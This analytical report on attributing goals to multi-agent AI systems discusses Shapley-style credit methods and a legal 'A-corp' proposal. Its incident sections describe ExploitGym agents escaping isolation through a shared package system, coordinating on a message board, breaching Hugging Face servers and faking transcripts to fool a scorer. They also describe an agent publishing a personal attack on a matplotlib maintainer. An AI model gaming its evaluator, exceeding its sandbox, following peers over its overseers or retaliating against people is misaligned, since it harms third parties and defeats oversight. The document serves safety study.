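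In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When the Rust version won, the other two agents gave up the versions their users had asked for. From then on, the group's plan to keep the winning version predicted what the losing agents did, and their original instructions didn't. So the best unit for attributing goals can change during a run, and here the agents changed it by making an agreement.

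### A whole more reliable than its parts

A team can also behave better than its members. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that AI developers should copy human institutions, which don't rely on everyone being trustworthy. For example, auditors check accounts, and reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them.

Waites built a writing system on this principle. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from a set of sources. A second, the Corroborator, compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if it contains anything they don't support. A third, the Critic, scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, so it can't excuse a weak argument on the grounds that it knows the evidence exists. The software prevents the Critic from opening the sources, regardless of its prompt.

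Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator rejected 52% of the documents it checked. Scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review from what turned out to be a list of search results. It first made up themes, which the Corroborator rejected. Its third draft just listed the papers, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth draft, which scored 85, the Composer refused to invent a review and suggested four alternatives.

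If the system works as Waites describes, the system as a whole sticks to its sources, but the Composer often doesn't in its first drafts. This is the reverse of the loan task, where the single agent had scruples that the team lacked.

The evidence is much weaker than Shen and colleagues', though. Waites acknowledges having no single agent for comparison and no version without separate roles. A 52% rejection rate doesn't show that the Corroborator rejected the right documents, and the rising scores came from the same Critic whose comments the Composer was trying to satisfy. The Composer's prompt also forbade fabrication, so the structure wasn't the only cause of the refusal, and a person supervised the work throughout.

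It is also unclear why checking should succeed here when reviewers helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams so little. One possible reason is that the Corroborator checks a whole document against its sources, while their reviewers approved one part of a program at a time. The safety lead, who did help, also dealt with the whole program.

### Which agent gets the credit

When a team does something good or bad, it is natural to ask which member was responsible. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, show that the answer depends on three choices. Their method changes an agent and measures how the team's score changes:

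effect of agent i = Σ w(S) × [score with S and i changed − score with only S changed]

Here S is a set of other agents that the researcher has also changed, and the weights w(S) determine how much each set counts. The researcher has to choose what counts as changing an agent, which weights to use, and what to score.

The weights matter most when agents duplicate one another. Suppose a kettle shop has two identical forecasting agents and earns an extra £100 from its pricing if at least one of them is working. Removing either one alone costs nothing, so a method that removes each agent separately gives them no credit. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages the loss from removing an agent over every order in which the agents could be removed. The first removal costs nothing and the second costs £100, so each agent gets £50. Lu and colleagues found a similar disagreement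 in a test of office tasks where two agents had the same role, but the two methods usually ranked agents fairly similarly.

The division of credit among agents also depends on whether the researcher removes them or replaces their models. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents gave most of the credit to the few that the team couldn't function without, while replacing each agent's model with another spread the credit much more evenly. Some researchers save money by asking a model to imagine the team without one of its members, but in a planning game these guesses were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases.

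The choice of score made the biggest difference in a team of medical agents. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the team's diagnostic accuracy and its score on medical ethics questions. The agents ranked in almost opposite order on the two measures. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other replacement. Replacing the models behind three such agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. Most of these differences are small, but they suggest that a team can score better on ethics when an agent's model is replaced and worse when the agent is removed.

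The same problem arises for the news team that promoted misinformation. Without the agent that wrote the ranking formula, there would have been no recommender, so removing that agent is a poor test of whether it was to blame. Giving its job to another model would show whether the mistake was specific to the original model. Having the manager tell the original agent what the misinformation score was for would show whether the fault lay in how the team had divided the work. Even clear results would only identify what caused the team to promote misinformation, and an agent could have caused that without wanting it.

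## Incidents with deployed systems and the question of responsibility

Investigators can't rerun a real incident with one agent replaced. They have the logs and sometimes the accounts of the people involved. They can still ask which goal attribution would have predicted what the system did next, and the records of two incidents from 2026 are detailed enough to try to answer that question.

### The attack on Hugging Face

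In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. But many found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied software packages, and over several days hundreds of them broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

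The agents were being tested and were not part of a product, but the servers were in everyday use. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts and messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Around 95% of them ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

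Most of these agents were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and according to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce a correct flag without breaking into anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and came to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it.

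"It wants a high score" therefore predicts the wrong behaviour unless we add what the agents believed. With that belief included, it predicts rather well. The agents looked for ways to fake the record of a proper break-in, and hoped to find out from Hugging Face's servers how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer, 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 with a wish to help their peers or the group. (The researchers didn't have time to check these tags carefully.)

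### The model, the agent and the group

The best evidence for a tendency in the model is that new agents built a message board after the earlier messages had been erased. Agents had been building such boards since May, during training. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package system, which erased the messages. It started new test runs the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built another board. They couldn't have read the old messages, but the weights had carried over, and OpenAI had trained the research model while the first boards were in use. The hypothesis that the model looks for other agents when it is stuck would have predicted the new board at a time when there was no group to have a goal.

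That tendency also depended on the scaffold. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. Using the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate of compromise by a factor of more than 100. The description "the model wants to break into things" is therefore a poor guide to what the same weights will do in other settings.

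Suppose we take one agent as the unit and say that it wants to pass its own task. An agent with the handle 49903 proposed that others set "trip-wires", scripts that would send the board information about the scorer after an agent had submitted its answer. The agent would have shut down by then, so its trip-wire could not help it. Minutes before finishing, 49903 put its own task first and deleted its script, because it judged that the script might spoil its submission.

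Other agents did take such risks for the group, and some crashed their own runs. But many of these volunteers thought they had already failed, because the flag appeared in their transcripts. One of them, with a very large budget left, hesitated and then agreed after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent that thinks it has already failed gives up little by helping, so these sacrifices are weaker evidence of a group goal than they seem.

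Still, most of what agents shared on the board did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. Both the sharing and the deleted trip-wire fit the description of an agent that wants to pass and helps other agents when it gives up little by doing so.

The group is the better unit for predicting large shifts in activity. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. The group could also do things that no member could do alone. For example, a trip-wire is useless to a lone agent, which stops running before the information arrives.

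But the group's goal would have been a poor guide to a particular agent's next step. The agents had conventions for reserving work and for vetoing one another's plans, but some ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step before going ahead. Part of the group's direction also came from a single coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that traced back to it. To that extent, "the group wants to fool the scorer" may be shorthand for what this agent wanted and others went along with.

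Whether the attack succeeded depends on which goal is chosen. In the security section of its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That is true if the objective was to get into Hugging Face. If the objective was to find a general way of fooling the scorer, the group had not done so by 13 July, the end of the period covered by the outside investigation. In the alignment section, OpenAI treated individual models as the actors and wrote that messages from their peers "caused those models to deviate from their goal".

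### Bad company or a bad group

This change of actor matches two explanations that the Cooperative AI Foundation offered in August 2026. Contact with the group may have made each agent more misaligned, or the group may itself have been an agent, less aligned than its members. To support the second explanation, the Foundation cites Shen and colleagues, who found that teams of agents often scored lower on ethics than single agents. The Foundation says the two mechanisms overlap and calls its claims about the incident somewhat speculative.

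Some of the transcripts support the first reading. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused because its instructions didn't cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The message seems to have changed what the first agent was willing to do.

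But contact sometimes had the opposite effect. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. A few agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and stayed out of it.

Selection and shared weights could also explain the agents' behavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been worse than average before they read it. Since nearly all of them ran on the same weights, they would also tend to react alike to the same situation, so their seven hundred similar decisions are not much evidence of one shared goal. The Foundation considers this sort of correlated failure dangerous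 in itself, because a whole population of agents can start misbehaving together without having planned to.

To control for this selection effect, researchers could save copies of many agents just before they found the board, then let a random half find it and hide it from the rest. They would have to do this in a simulation, with no real companies involved. If the agents without a board attacked outside companies just as often, contact would have made little difference to their behaviour.

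The next step would be to cut some of the exposed agents off from the board without erasing what they had read. If contact had made each agent more misaligned, these agents should often continue the attack alone, or at least cut corners on the next task. If the misalignment lay in how the group worked, they should mostly return to their own tasks while the group carried on without them.

Another useful test would change the group's procedure but keep the same agents. The software could withhold each stolen password until five randomly chosen agents had approved its use. If the group then used far fewer stolen passwords, that would suggest that individual agents still objected to using them and that the old procedure had let the group act without considering those objections. This would resemble Agrawal and colleagues' result that agents can defer to a person when alone but not when together.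 If the five agents approved every request, the problem would lie in the individual agents.

The evidence from July doesn't settle this. Many agents noticed that the attack was out of bounds, but such concerns rarely changed what they did. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others reported problems to the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority. A lone agent of this kind might have done the same, or being in a group might have made the agents less likely to act on their concerns.

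It matters which reading is right partly because they lead to different forecasts. If contact makes agents worse, training them to ignore strangers should be enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation also expects groups like this to drift towards more ambitious goals than their members started with, because an agent with a large goal has the most reason to recruit others, and ideas that lead agents to seek influence will spread furthest. It admits that the incident gives this mixed support. The agents sought help when they were stuck, but after several days and a major break-in, the group was still trying to pass a test.

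### One agent and its operator

The second case involves far fewer agents but is no easier to describe. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request to add it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

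Shambaugh then studied the account's activity and reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing every step, but, as he acknowledges, a person could have told the agent beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way.

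The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, according to The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator used OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines, and switched between models from several companies. OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. The operator found the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" in this agent's file, and could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the wording.

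If the statement is honest, the operator's goal predicts the offers of code but not the attack, which was unlikely to get code accepted. It also doesn't explain why the operator kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The attack is also hard to attribute to any single model's goal, because the operator kept changing models and no public record shows which one wrote the post.

The persona file is a better guide to the agent's behavior. Its instruction "Don't stand down" lets us predict that the agent will resist when a maintainer turns it away, whichever model reads the file. But an agent could also refuse to stand down by politely asking for a second opinion, so something else, perhaps in the model, turned persistence into a personal attack. If the agent wrote that line itself, the file isn't an independent source of the goal, and the goal is best attributed to the whole loop of model,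 file and scaffold that kept rewriting its own instructions.

The agent's later behavior fits a goal of getting code accepted better than a grudge against Shambaugh. It kept offering changes to other projects and writing about its experiences. It also wrote that its operator had told it, after the attack, to stop wasting tokens on arguments with maintainers. Shambaugh rightly gave this comment little weight, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

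Researchers could test these attributions with little effort by giving several models the same persona file, having a simulated maintainer reject their code, and then repeating the test without the two lines. If every model attacks the maintainer with the lines and none does without them, the attacks depend on the file. If one model attacks either way, the tendency belongs to that model, at least in OpenClaw. A third version of the test would start with a harmless file and let the agent edit it for a week.

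The result might well be a mixture. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that Shambaugh doesn't regard attacks that operators order and attacks that emerge by themselves as mutually exclusive threats.

Attributing a goal to an AI system or to one of its parts does not settle who is responsible for what the system does. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having wanted anyone bitten. Human operators have also split a harmful purpose into tasks that each looked harmless, so that the operator had the goal and none of the AI agents did.

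### Why courts would need a unit

Arbel and colleagues also connect responsibility to goals in their work on how law should count AI systems. They distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification ties each AI action to a human being, much as banks must tie each account to a customer. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

Even thin identification was hard in both cases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, it blamed an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the break-in to one of its models on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The operator of the matplotlib agent has published a statement but is still anonymous.

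Some legal scholars think thin identification is enough, because the only question is how to divide rights and duties among people when a machine causes harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, and form their own subgoals along the way. Making the owner pay does little good if the owner could not have prevented the harm, so in such cases they want to penalize the AI itself.

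The Hugging Face case shows how hard it would be to direct a punishment at the right target. OpenAI deactivated the research model and locked away its weights, which treats the model as the unit to act against. This makes sense as prevention, but it would deter only agents that cared whether their model survived, and the recorded reasoning is mostly about passing a test. Punishing the coordinators was impossible because the runs of the eleven most important ones had ended by early on 12 July.

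The one penalty the agents expected was that the scorer would fail them for cheating, so many of them worked on falsifying their transcripts. Those that believed they had already failed became the obvious recruits for dangerous experiments. Human law has the same difficulty with defendants who own nothing, since they have little to fear from a fine.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would give AI systems something to lose because it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. Each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate traceable to the owners, which would provide thin identification. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AIs.

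They expect the thick kind of identity to develop by itself. An AI needs money and computing power to get whatever it wants, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager would therefore have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to audit the rest. A-corps whose managers chose badly would squander resources, lose out to competitors and close, so the survivors would tend to pursue a coherent set of goals. Such an A-corp should take precautions to avoid paying damages, even if none of the AIs inside it cares about the law.

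This reverses the usual order of inquiry. In the story of the home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself, a court would ask whose certificate authorised the connection to the defence contractor's network, and would not have to decide whether the copies are one AI or many. The rules would partly determine which unit has a goal.

The agents on the message board came up with something similar. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Like a court, the agents needed to know whose approval counted, and they began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A later wave of agents picked up the practice from the board.

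A signature shows only who holds the key. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and nothing tied the first key in a chain to anyone. An A-corp's certificate could be tied to its registered owners, but it would not show that the AIs inside the A-corp share a goal. The proposal relies entirely on incentives and competition to make them share one.

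### Objections to the A-corp

An obvious objection is that this treats software as a person. Arbel and colleagues answer that their reasoning is purely pragmatic, and that AI systems need only respond to penalties, not be conscious. This is the interpretationist's standard again, and it seems a fair answer, but it turns the objection into an empirical question about whether the AIs do respond to penalties. If an A-corp's AIs didn't adjust to fines, the A-corp would be a legal person but not a useful unit.

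Competition between A-corps also corrects mistakes slowly. A badly run A-corp might do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt, and one that hid its offences well might never go bankrupt.

A more specific problem is that some acts need no certificate. A contract without one would be void, so an A-corp would have good reason to use its certificate when it buys something. But publishing an insult or breaking into a server doesn't depend on legal recognition, so an A-corp's agents could leave the certificate out. The emphasis on resources suggests a partial answer, because those agents would run on computing power that somebody had bought, and the purchase would leave a record. That record wouldn't help with someone running an agent at home, outside the system. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and consider making A-corps compulsory for some purposes.

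They also take up two objections about power. The first is that an A-corp might obey the law only until it was strong enough to stop. The second is that firms run by AIs might accumulate so much wealth that people gradually lose their influence. Human ownership offers some protection against the second danger, since the profits would still belong to people even though AIs would make the decisions. It helps less with the first, because fines can deter an A-corp only while courts are still able to impose them.

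### What gets into the record

Most of the evidence about these incidents was supplied or controlled by people with a stake in it. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators, who had proposed close equivalents of six of them in an earlier post. It could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it limited direct quotations of its models' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. In the other case, the fullest account comes from the target of the attack, and the rest comes from an anonymous person who had good reason to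 want to appear careless rather than malicious.

Gaps in the record also affected the account of what happened. The first transcripts OpenAI supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A later set covered more than 90% of what agents did on the board, but it came from a search for agents that had used the board, so it left out tens of thousands of others that ran in the same tests. Without their transcripts, nobody can compare the agents on the board with those that never found it, and that comparison is needed to test the Cooperative AI Foundation's two readings.

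The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which searched and summarised them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Such an error would make many agents look like a single agent. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also faked the recorded output of commands, although all the fakes that the investigators found were small tests.

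People write up the incidents that alarm them, not the cases where an agent comes across a message board and carries on with its work. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose its incidents because they involved several agents, so they can't be used to estimate how often groups are the source of trouble.

Even careful investigators have to name an actor before they can describe what it did. Hugging Face blamed one agent system, but later investigators counted about 700 agents. "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was the name of an agent, but Wijk and colleagues took it for a stage in some large collective project until their third visit.
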